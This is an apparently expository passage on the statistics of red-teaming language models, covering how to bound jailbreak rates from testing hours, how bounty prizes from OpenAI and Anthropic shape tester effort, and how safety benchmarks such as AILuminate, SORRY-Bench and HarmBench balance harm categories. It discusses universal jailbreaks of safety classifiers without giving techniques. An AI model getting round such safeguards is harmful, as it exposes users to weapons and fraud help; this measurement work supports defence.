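This is the rule of three with hours in place of attempts. For the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper limit is about 0.04 jailbreaks per hour, or one every 25 hours. A single success also gives only a rough estimate. If one tester finds a break after seven hours, the 95% interval for the average time runs from about 2 to 280 hours. Both calculations assume a constant rate, although testers learn as they go and may run out of ideas.

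OpenAI reports how well its models resist jailbreaks as the attacker's budget grows. It expects the results to vary more at high budgets, partly because they depend on the grader being right in every scenario.

A team dividing its budget can also use hours to estimate how much effort it takes to learn about each category. Hours play the same role as the cost per attempt in cost-weighted Neyman allocation. But a category where experts need many hours per break isn't necessarily a low priority. If a failure there would be catastrophic, the few attackers able to spend that long may matter most.

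### Prizes

In a bounty programme, outside testers choose what to work on, but the developer influences their choice through the payments. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for ChatGPT agent offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several jailbreaks. OpenAI therefore chose the subject for the severity of its potential harms and paid more for a single jailbreak that worked on every question.

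If a tester has probability $\lambda_h$ per hour of finding a prizewinning failure in category $h$, and the prize is $b_h$, the tester's expected pay is $\lambda_h b_h$ per hour. If a fraud failure takes 20 hours to find on average and pays $250, the tester earns $12.50 an hour. If a weapons failure takes 2,000 hours to find, its prize must exceed $25,000 before a tester interested only in money will prefer to look for it. Setting prizes in proportion to severity alone may leave the hardest categories with too few testers.

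Competition widens the gap. When only the first finder gets paid, ten equally skilled testers each have about a one in ten chance of winning, even if all of them would eventually succeed. They also have a reason to keep their methods secret. Secrecy wastes effort when several people pursue the same idea, but it makes their campaigns more independent.

Anthropic's 2025 tests of its *Constitutional Classifiers*, which filter dangerous questions about weapons, show how much effort prizes can attract. In the first test, which offered a top reward of $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found no universal jailbreak. In a later public challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

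The public challenge produced one complete success per 925 hours, but many participants were presumably much less skilled than a professional red team, so the average is a poor guide to how long an expert would need. Prizes are a good way to search for rare, severe failures because the developer pays mostly for success. Like other searches, they don't measure failure rates well, and participants may not report failed attacks.

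### Equal counts in benchmarks

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for official tests. Each set has about 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. If the prompts were a random sample, the rule of three would give every hazard with no failures the same upper limit on its failure rate, about 0.3%, whatever its severity.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is an older benchmark that divides 440 basic requests equally among 44 much narrower topics. Its researchers balanced the topics because earlier test sets had not. Across ten of those sets, requests about fraud were more than three times as common as requests about self-harm.

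The balance disappears when the topics are grouped into broader domains.

| Domain in SORRY-Bench | Topics | Basic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes or other legal wrongs | 19 | 190 |
| Potentially inappropriate subjects | 15 | 150 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 50 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 50 |

Ten requests are also too few to measure how safely a system handles one topic. Even if they were a random sample and the system handled all ten safely, its failure rate could be as high as 26%. The benchmark includes 20 variations of each request in language or style, which help show whether wording matters. But they all come from the same ten requests, so they add much less information than 200 separate requests would.

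*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), built mainly to compare attack methods, divides its 400 text requests unevenly. Copyright accounts for 100 of them, compared with about 57 under an equal split, and the other six categories share the remaining 300. A system's overall score therefore depends heavily on whether it reproduces song lyrics and passages from books. A red team that copied HarmBench's split would devote a quarter of its attempts to copyright, which few people would rank among the most severe harms.
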